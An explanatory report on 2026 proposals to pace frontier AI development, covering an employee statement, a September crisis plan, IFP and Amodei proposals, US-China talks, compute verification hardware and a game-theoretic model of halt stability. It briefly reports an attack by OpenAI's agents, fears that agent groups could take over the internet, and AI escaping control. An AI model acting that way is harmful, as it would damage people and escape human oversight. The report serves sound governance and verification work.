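On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

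The employees asked the US government to back international work on technology and institutions that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause or even an immediate slowdown, though the press typically presented the letter as a call for one, as in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They set no threshold or date, and did not say what should trigger the use of the tools. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause in 2023 and left the means of checking it for later. The employees wanted the means developed without settling whether to use them, much as Barnett and Scher had done with their Off Switch.

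Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that countries and companies must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

### A deal made in weeks

A plan published in September 2026 describes how a government could slow AI at short notice, mostly with tools it already has. It begins with an American president convinced that superintelligence could escape human control. He calls AI executives and security advisers to the White House, where some executives admit that they have no good plan for stopping because their competitors might undercut them. The author calls the next few weeks "the scramble".

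| Stage | Length | What happens | How governments check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble | 2 to 4 weeks | The president decides to act and gets a first deal | Whatever they already trust |
| Interim deal | About 3 months | Strict rules for the largest data centers, and a crash program to build better verification | Spies, satellites and inspectors |
| Durable deal | Not set | More countries join, and Congress may take part | The new verification system |
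| Safe superintelligence | Not set | Development resumes, if people want it and know how to do it safely | Not set |

The author does not think a treaty could come first. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to put into effect. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, and a group of about 15 people made the main decisions. The crisis is a closer match for the politics of an AI deal than for the evidence leaders would have. American aircraft had photographed the Soviet missile sites, so President Kennedy knew what the threat was, but a photograph of a data center can't show that a model inside it is about to become dangerous.

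The interim deal would stop companies before they reached unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Until a president decided that this was close, companies could continue frontier training as they do now. The author's reasons for not stopping today are that there is no political will for it and that developers have learned useful things from the models of the past few years.

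The line may be hard to identify in time. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August, according to IFP. If experts disagree about whether the process has begun, a president will struggle to choose the last safe moment to stop it. One reader of the plan objected that pausing now would be simpler and more robust than agreeing to pause later "at just the right moment". Another doubted that President Trump could be alarmed enough to call the meeting at all.

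In the United States, the companies would sign a Pacing Charter that sets out what they will not do, how they will check on one another, and how they will report to the government. Signing would be voluntary, though the government could reward companies that sign and pressure those that don't.

The American lead would leave some time to bring in China. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped, partly because Chinese companies could no longer learn from new American models. Gan's example gave a similar figure, 12 months. The United States could probably stop alone for the three months of the interim deal and still be ahead. But the author would not want it to go far without China, and the lead could disappear at once if somebody stole the best model. IFP says that AI companies cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state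 from stealing it.

### Why the advanced tools can wait

Most plans that call for better verification aim to have at least some of it ready before relying on it. The AI Futures Project rewrote Plan A to put its crash program before the pause. The September plan leaves most of the work until after the pause begins, and its author argues that many people now working on verification have their priorities wrong.

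The argument depends on the work becoming much easier once a president had committed to a deal. Fewer than 100 people were working seriously on verification full time when the author wrote. The author would not be surprised if that number then grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to up to 100,000 people, including veterans of arms control and intelligence. Money would no longer be scarce, and advanced AI might do some of the research. A year of one specialist's work on a secure chip today might therefore save the crash program only a few days.

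Governments also wouldn't trust an unfamiliar device in the first week of a crisis, so the author would leave three kinds of work until the interim deal has begun: secure controls inside chips, cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained, and elaborate systems for two countries to check each other. Before the crisis, specialists should prepare what officials could use on the first day, such as inspection procedures, records of where chips have gone, and heat and satellite monitoring. They should also draft the memo for the emergency meeting and work out what the United States and China would each do if they failed to agree.

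Like Al Ramiah and colleagues, the author takes Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine program, as a model. The author points out that the federal government spent about $4.6 trillion on pandemic relief, and that a tiny fraction of that would far exceed everything ever spent on AI verification. The relief spending shows that governments will spend freely in an emergency, but most of it supported households, businesses and local governments, so it doesn't show that spending produces technology quickly. Vaccine developers also had years of earlier research to build on. If specialists put off work on the advanced tools until the interim deal, the crash program will have less research to build on.

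One reader found the argument compelling but still wanted some of this research to continue, and suggested choosing projects by how soon they could be used. A prototype to verify that chips are only running inference could be ready fairly soon after the scramble, while a system for proving how a model was trained is more speculative.

### What could go undetected in three months

Spies and satellites will miss some chips, but a short deal can tolerate more hidden chips than a long one. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret clusters of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, a cluster that size could perform:

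100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days

That is about 60% of the compute used to train Grok 4, and about 6% of what the largest run at the end of 2026 would use if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. Better algorithms would not change the result much in so short a time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it improves by about a third in three months, or by about 80% at the tenfold yearly rate that IFP cites. A cheat would be much further ahead after two or three years, so the controls for the interim deal would not be good enough for the durable one.

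The September plan is meant to prevent AI from improving AI, so research by existing models is the bigger danger, as it is under MIRI's draft and Plan A. Satellites could not distinguish such research from ordinary customer service. Inspectors could detect it if they were allowed to read what the models were doing. The author seems to expect countries to allow this, since in a crisis they might accept rough and invasive checks that they would otherwise refuse. It is much less certain that China or the United States would show the other its most valuable code.

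Three months is also a short time to finish the next stage, the crash program. The author estimates how long the scramble and the interim deal would last, but not how long the crash program would take. If it ran late, the two governments would have to extend the deal with the same rough checks or let it lapse.

### Inspectors who look at the cables

Another reader of the plan had previously argued that human auditors are enough to verify a broad slowdown. In this reader's view, specialists make the mistake of choosing a limit that is hard to check, such as a ban on certain kinds of training, and then spending years inventing equipment that can check it without revealing secrets. Governments could instead choose a limit that an inspector can check by looking.

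The reader's example is the fast network that links racks of servers for large training runs, often with InfiniBand cabling. If a deal banned those connections at large sites, an inspector could check for them by walking through the building. The inspector would learn nothing useful for stealing a model, so the host would have less reason to object. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to divide chips into small groups relies on the same idea.

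The reader accepts that the method leaves out a lot. A country could still use its chips to look for better algorithms, and the ban would gradually lose its effect. Someone could also reconnect the cables after the inspector left, so the deal would need cameras or frequent visits. Advances in distributed training make missing cables weaker evidence of compliance each year. The reader still thinks a partial ban is worth having because it allows time to develop better tools and build more political support.

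From there, the reader suggests moving through tiers of access. The first agreements would restrict only what inspectors can check from the outside or with a quick visit. Later agreements could allow more kinds of work, but inspectors would need to see more of what the chips were doing. This gives governments something to do at once, and it makes clear that a country that wants to keep training small models during a halt has to accept closer inspection by foreigners.

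### The case for better tools before a deal

The September plan was a response to people who think the United States should make a deal with China only once it has tools that give high assurance against cheating. They understandably worry that if inspectors miss a large project, the country that complied will lose its lead, and people may not trust a second agreement.

IFP takes a milder form of this position. It says arms control suggests that countries often won't enter an agreement until they can verify it. Like the reader who favors human auditors, it thinks governments could verify a deal today by intrusive means, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centers. But it considers those means so burdensome that, without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". IFP wants to avoid a halt, but this is not much of an objection for someone who wants one.

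IFP does not think that the automation of AI research justifies a slowdown yet, so its 23 recommendations are meant to prepare for pacing without starting it. Government experts would first decide which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, defenses against AI-enabled attacks or serving customers. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

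IFP proposes a verification consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing advanced AI. The consortium would decide what needs checking and by when, fund research teams, and get them hardware for experiments. Small teams would struggle to afford this hardware themselves, since one rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions, but companies could lend it to them. IFP also wants the consortium to build a complete data center whose work outsiders can verify.

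The most useful proposal may be a contest in which each team gets its own small cluster and signs mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. The organizers would award prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for proving that another team had broken one. Teams could modify or attack the equipment on their own clusters, as a government could in its own data centers. Unlike ordinary laboratory tests, the contest would show which tools work against an opponent.

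In case a deal comes early, IFP recommends that intelligence agencies find out now where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, since the agencies would have to police the agreement. The September plan recommends much the same. The two differ mainly on when to develop the other tools. IFP would start now with a wide set of programs, while the September plan would leave most of the work to the crash program. IFP's approach looks safer because it costs little compared with the AI industry and still helps if the emergency never comes. The September plan is right, however, that a verification community of 50 to 100 people can't do everything, and that a president with two weeks to act couldn't wait for a perfect chip.

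### How an interim deal would end

The September plan contains no test for resuming. Its author lists questions that someone should answer before the emergency, including what conditions would end the pacing, who would sign off and how either side could leave without a collapse. The author also asks whether anyone can describe the durable deal precisely enough to know when the world has reached it.

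One of these questions concerns the motives of whoever decides when to end the halt. AI companies would profit from resuming early, so they shouldn't control the decision. But an agency whose budget and authority depend on the halt would have a reason never to end it. The author wants a process that neither group can capture but does not propose one. Most of the earlier plans gave the decision to a council or a regulator without discussing what that body would gain from either choice.

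The three-month figure is an estimate of how long the first deal should last, not a promise that training will restart. A government might therefore refuse to sign if it suspects that three months will become ten years. Or it might sign, wait for the deadline and restart training at full speed with all the chips it has installed in the meantime. The author asks whether the deal should also limit the buildup of chips and research into better methods, but doesn't answer.

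Safety research would have to continue during the deal, or the extra time would be of little use. How to allow it is also unsettled, because experiments that make models safer can also make them more capable. The author considers moving computing power to safety work, with some cap on the capability it produces, or leaving the chips idle.

### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei, who heads a company that any deal would bind, cited the recent acceleration and the attack by OpenAI's agents as reasons for slowing down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

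He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Studying the dangers of AI on those models, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that the research done during a delay matters more than how long the delay lasts.

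Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, as some bank supervisors do at banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic committed to the first step, which would let outsiders check a company's promises without new hardware, but only if the company agrees to it.

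At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

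On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training and would require a company with a much stronger new model to wait before using it to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Amodei again rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

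Anthropic will begin with its own, shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

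These waits are short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, a company would have to go through this many new models to gain one year:

Number of models = 365 days ÷ length of the wait

Waits of 90 days per model would add up to a year after about four models, waits of 60 days after about six, and waits of 14 days after 26. The actual delay would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. The six-week delay in training may therefore slow Anthropic more than the first few waits combined.

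The proposals from the second half of 2026 differ a good deal in whether they would stop anything.

| Proposal | Would it stop any training? | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No, it asks for tools | Not specified |
| September plan | Yes, short of recursive self-improvement, for about three months at first | Intelligence agencies, inspectors and rival companies |
| IFP | No, it prepares thresholds and tools for later | Intelligence agencies at first, then new technology |
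| Amodei, September | No, companies would limit their speed | Evaluators inside companies |
| White House accord | No | The companies themselves, with audits |
| Amodei, November | Only runs the government blocks as too risky | Government, outside testers and evaluators inside companies |

### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing a company of helping to write its industry's rules to protect itself from competitors. The accusation has some force, because a rich company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one. But a company seeking protection would normally want federal law to replace stricter state laws, and would want compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *On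 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The company with the strongest new model would also face the longest waits, and that company may well be Anthropic.

Dave Karpf shares the suspicion of Amodei's motives but wants more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and doesn't think companies should police themselves. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay, which suggests the leading companies did not expect the plan to hurt them much.

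People who want a halt found the November offer far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He thinks the driver has to stop. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, supported much of the proposed law but rejected its underlying assumption that careful companies can make the risks very small. He also thinks that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic pushes other companies to race.

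The two groups of critics disagree about how dangerous the next models are, and changing the length of the waiting period would not settle that. If careful testing can catch the dangers, a wait of 60 to 90 days gives testers useful time. If nobody knows how to control a much more capable model, testers will need a way to refuse approval and make the refusal last. The proposed power to block risky training in Amodei's plan comes closest to this, so its details matter more than the number of days.

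### Talks between the United States and China

None of these American proposals would bind Chinese companies. Binding them would take an agreement between the two governments. When Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. It would in any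 case cover the use of AI in war, not the training of new models.

The published accounts of the two summits mention no agreement on verification. An incident channel is useful in an emergency and would have given the United States somewhere to report an attack like the one in July. But each country decides what to report, and neither can inspect anything. In MIRI's six-stage path to a halt, the United States and China would start tracking chips and researching verification before they began exchanging reports. So far they have set up a way to report incidents but have announced no joint work on chip tracking or verification research.

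IFP recommends using the dialogue to begin that work. The two countries could develop similar guidelines for automated AI research, since companies from both signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. They could also discuss which verification tools each would accept and whether to inspect each other or have a third party do it. These modest steps would not commit anyone to slowing down. Engineers could also design much better equipment if they knew what both governments would allow into their data centers.

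American export policy complicates the offer. IFP and Amodei both want the United States to tighten its chip controls while it talks to China about safety. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months, which stronger measures could in the best case extend to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more time to slow down safely, and perhaps more leverage, but China might see a deal on those terms as a promise to stay behind. The September plan includes what would make China trust a deal in its list of open questions.

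One of the export bills, the Chip Security Act, would also create a small part of the verification system. The bill, which IFP and Amodei both support, aims to stop smuggling by requiring advanced AI chips to report their location. If Congress passes it, governments would have a better record of where new American chips go, even if they never agree to a halt. The record would not show what the chips are doing, and without an agreement China would have little reason to install similar tracking in its own chips.

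## How long verification takes to build and how long a halt can wait

The plans allow very different amounts of time for building verification. The September plan gives its interim deal about three months, Plan A's first pause lasts about a year, and MIRI's draft allows two years to register the smallest clusters. Other researchers have estimated how long the equipment itself would take to build, and Gan's model gives an idea of how long a halt could hold in the meantime.

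### Controls inside the chip

Most estimates for on-chip mechanisms go back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They propose a security module in every high-end AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had approved, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. It could also help an owner prove how much computing a training run used without revealing the data.

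Many products already contain this kind of technology. An iPhone uses it to block unapproved apps, and Google uses it to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centers. But the commercial versions typically can't withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as a government cheating on a treaty. CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

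The estimated time to build the controls depends on who might attack the chips. Scher and colleagues consider a capable state that may try to defeat the controls but would face serious consequences if caught. For that case, they take from the CNAS report an estimate of two to five years for strong controls, and only months for weaker ones that might still be workable. They knew of no significant progress since that report, so they restarted the two-to-five-year count from November 2025.

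Finished designs then have to be installed in data centers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of four years if installation has to wait for new chips. They think governments could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, but only if the governments already know where those chips are.

Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One is a secure counter for the FLOP a chip performs. NVIDIA designed the H100's existing counters for debugging, and Ansari thinks they would be the weakest option against cheating. An alternative design would spread 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip. They would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors, so space is less of an obstacle than security and testing.

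Like CNAS, Ansari thinks chips that show signs of tampering are enough for a treaty, as long as inspectors can look at them. Such chips are easier to make than chips nobody can tamper with. Ansari also warns that the controls could be ready too late to impose, because they depend on a handful of companies making almost all advanced chips, and that concentration may not last much longer than the development work.

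Two rival governments would also have to trust the chip factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture, so it recommends several overlapping checks.

### Devices outside the chip

Equipment attached to the outside of existing chips could be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the July 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, estimates that designing, building and installing it might take as little as several months of focused work. The devices can be simple, and older factories can make them. The two sides can also build them together, whereas nobody can check the full structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

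A complete system would take longer. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could within a few years with a serious effort. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the treaty covers secret military and intelligence work. A simpler treaty might need less time.

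They outline two designs in which the operator hands over short codes that commit it to particular data and software, like the hashes in Shavit's scheme. The first produces the codes with confidential computing, a feature that lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Some leading AI chips already have this feature, so governments could introduce the design quickly for those chips. The second uses new network equipment to produce codes for all the data passing between chips. It relies on mature technology, but nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be at full scale.

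In either case, a neutral data center would later receive the real data, confirm that it matches the codes and test it against the rules. Rival governments would have to build and guard this data center together. Harack and colleagues also want researchers to test confidential computing against extremely skilled attackers and develop ways to inspect and continuously monitor data center hardware.

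The table adds up the estimates on the assumption that serious work starts in January 2027.

| Method | Estimated time | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker on-chip controls | Months | During 2027 |
| Off-chip devices | Several months at best | Late 2027 at the earliest |
| A full system for data center rules | A few years, with serious effort | Around 2030 to 2032 |
| Strong on-chip controls, retrofitted | 2 to 5 years, plus 1 to 2 to install | 2030 to 2034 |
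| Strong on-chip controls in new chips | 2 to 5 years, plus 4 to spread | 2033 to 2036 |

These estimates are all informed guesses about equipment that nobody has built at scale. A crash program might build it sooner than estimated, as predicted in the September plan. Alexander's estimate of one to two years for Plan A's technology falls between the estimates for simple devices and for a full system.

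### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker and colleagues published the same month as the Oxford report, compares the methods by how much assurance they could give and what obstacles remain. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they describe six layers of verification. Each layer could eventually be enough to check compliance on its own, and the others would serve as backups if it failed.

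| Layer | Ready now? | Main strength | Main problem or remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Largely | Simple, with many precedents | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Largely | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Largely | One country may be able to do it alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |
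| Network taps | No | Can fit onto existing chips | Building the taps and software that compares traffic with declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | No | Can fit onto existing chips | Building tamper-proof enclosures and predicting how much power declared work should use |
| Security features in chips | No | Could leave the smallest margin of error | Vetting the designs and persuading chipmakers to adopt them |

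With little preparation, the first three layers could provide some assurance, though nobody knows how much. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until developers make substantial progress on them. They recommend running pilot programs and having teams try to defeat the equipment before anyone relies on it.

The six layers are also meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. At 40% utilization, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, which is 16 times MIRI's limit for a new model. The layers therefore suit a deal about frontier training better than they suit MIRI's draft, which covers clusters as small as 17 chips.

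### What governments could enforce now

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments have to stop anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing secret sites. They sort the measures in eight earlier proposals by these tasks and ask at what cluster size each task becomes too hard.

They judge that governments could already manage the first two tasks, if necessary by using MIRI's rules for switching off chips and stopping untracked production. Better equipment would mainly let more chips keep running, making the agreement cheaper and easier to accept.

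There is no such fallback for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which software searched satellite images for data centers. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, though four is a small sample. Two of the eight proposals, Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, list no measures for finding hidden sites.

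Inspectors could visit every known large site, but a hidden site would not be on any list. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s.

Their assessment of the first two tasks covers only the technology. They assume that each government enforces the rules at home and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. Even if a government could cut the power to a rival's data centers, it would still need the rival's permission to send in inspectors.

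### Trials on real hardware

Engineers have begun testing some of this equipment. Amodo is putting network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips as part of a system for re-running recorded work. It has separate projects on power analysis and on wiping chips' memory, which some verification methods require.

Lucid Computing's testbed uses racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. The government-funded team that attacks the equipment has authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This should make Lucid's results more informative than a company's tests of its own product. Neither project yet involves two governments that distrust each other, or a facility close to the size of a frontier data center.

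Other tests have used measurements from working computers. Ansari describes software that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who are. The 2026 power-meter study did test disguised training, and most attempts to disguise it failed within a day.

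Some of these tools can check only one kind of claim, for example that a group of chips is running only inference. Amodo therefore wants governments and companies to say which claims they most need to check. Until they do, engineers may spend part of the available time on tools that no treaty uses.

### Why a halted leader has time to respond

Gan's model follows two countries from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The follower, six months behind, advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion:

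Follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the gap

At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows, so it slows down and needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

If both countries halt, the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. After a year the follower has four times as many chips. Because the pace of research rises with the square root of computing capacity, it can then do its own research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating at that point will therefore need less time to catch up than one that started on the first day.

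The response window is the time available to discover the cheating and respond. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its program. Gan's main example assumes the leader can restart immediately.

### The condition for cooperation

Each government chooses whether to halt or to advance in secret. Gan assigns these values to the outcomes for a country, not counting what it pays for monitoring.

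| | The other country halts | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In these numbers, survival is worth 1 and control over AI is worth 4, and the two countries split control equally if they both do the same thing. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both halt, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and halting costs 0.2. The value when both halt is therefore:

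0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring can solve this problem because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own program. Both countries then race, which lowers the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

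Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every cheat. If the chance of discovery within the response window is p, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average. A p of about 32% brings this down to 2.5, the value of complying.

Gan measures monitoring as a rate, the average number of times a month it would expose a secret program. When the window is shorter, the rate has to be higher to give the same 32% chance:

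Monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ response window in months

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint halt compared with a race, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. One unit of monitoring costs each country 27:

Monitoring they will pay for = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056

Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 6.9 months.

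| Month of the halt | Response window | Monitoring needed | Value of halting after paying for it | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, when the deal stops being worth its cost. By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would do better to race than to pay for the monitoring.

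### What moves the date

Gan changes the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The country that discovers cheating needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| It needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
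| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing capacity as the leader | Cannot start |

The follower in the main example does less safety research than the leader. A deal that required it to match the leader would make the halt safer for both countries. In Gan's simulation, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month halt by 32%. If the risk in the payoffs falls by the same proportion, the value of a joint halt rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and a response window of 5.4 months is enough.

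Halving the cost of monitoring lets each country pay for twice as much of it, so they can manage with a window of about 3.5 months. The deal would still hold after month 31.8, because the planned halt lasts 36 months and a country that cheated after that point would not have time to catch up before training restarts. Gan calculates the effects of shared safety research and cheaper monitoring separately, so the two extensions can't be added together.

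### The assumptions behind month 18.9

Gan says the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The model is therefore more useful for comparing changes than for predicting when a real agreement would fail.

The standard for deterrence is low. At the start of the halt, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret program, and an attempt to cheat would succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of discovery within the first 12-month window would need a monitoring rate of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. Governments that believe successful cheating could end the world will probably want at least that much monitoring.

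The model also counts being overtaken as a defeat. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's halted models, but the leader still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches expert-level AI first, that cheating would not have been decisive. On the other hand, the main example assumes a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own secret program. If that window also shrinks as computing grows, the limit can come as early as month 12.4.

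When Gan raises the chance of catastrophe in a race from 40% to 80%, the figure in the scenario behind the model, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart the race is then not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the halt makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after about six months, and the deal holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Forethought raised a similar problem with Plan A's threat to destroy the chips.

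The follower in the main example is probably weaker than China. Its own research matches what a country with 1.7% of the leader's computing power could do, while IFP estimates that China has about a tenth of the United States' computing power. By the square-root rule, a tenth of the computing power gives about a third of the research speed. That speed falls between two cases that Gan calculates, one in which the deal lasts until month 8.0 and one in which it lasts until month 2.5. IFP also estimates that the American lead is eight months, two months longer than in the example, which would make the deal last somewhat longer.

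The window shrinks in the model because computing capacity keeps growing, and governments can influence that growth. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit chip production, which would make the window shrink more slowly. Plan A would add chips for years before a pause from 2035 to 2040, so it depends heavily on cheap monitoring and on being able to destroy the chips.

### A three-month deal and a two-year registration

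The September plan's interim deal and MIRI's chip registration can both be compared with these limits. The last two rows are based on the assumption that work on the equipment starts on the same day as the halt.

| | Three-month interim deal | Two-year chip registration |
|---|---|---|
| Response window at the end | About 11 months | 5.7 months |
| Main example, month 18.9 | 16 months to spare | 5 months too late |
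| Shared safety research, month 25.5 | 22 months to spare | 1.5 months to spare |
| Half the monitoring cost, month 31.8 | 29 months to spare | 8 months to spare |
| Two months needed to restart, month 10.9 | 8 months to spare | 13 months too late |
| Off-chip devices | Probably not ready | Could be ready |
| Strong on-chip controls, retrofitted | Not ready | Not ready |

The interim deal would end well within Gan's time limit, but it leaves very little time to build verification devices. Even the most optimistic estimate for off-chip devices is several months, so the deal would probably end with little more than the inspectors, informants and satellites it started with. Governments could reasonably plan for a first deal of nine or ten months instead. That would give engineers a chance to install simple devices in the largest data centers, and it would still end before month 10.9. If China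 is as strong a rival as it may be, the longer deal would be risky unless the two countries also limited new chips.

The two-year registration overruns the limit in the main example, but this is less serious than it looks because only small clusters take that long. Under MIRI's timetable, every cluster of more than 100 chips is registered by day 100, when the response window is still about 11 months. A cheat would have to link very many of the remaining clusters to run the kind of national program that Gan models.

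By month 18.9, the bigger problem is the cost of monitoring the chips already on the register. MIRI's power-off rule makes monitoring cheap, but leaving chips idle makes the halt itself more expensive, which reduces how much each country will pay for monitoring.

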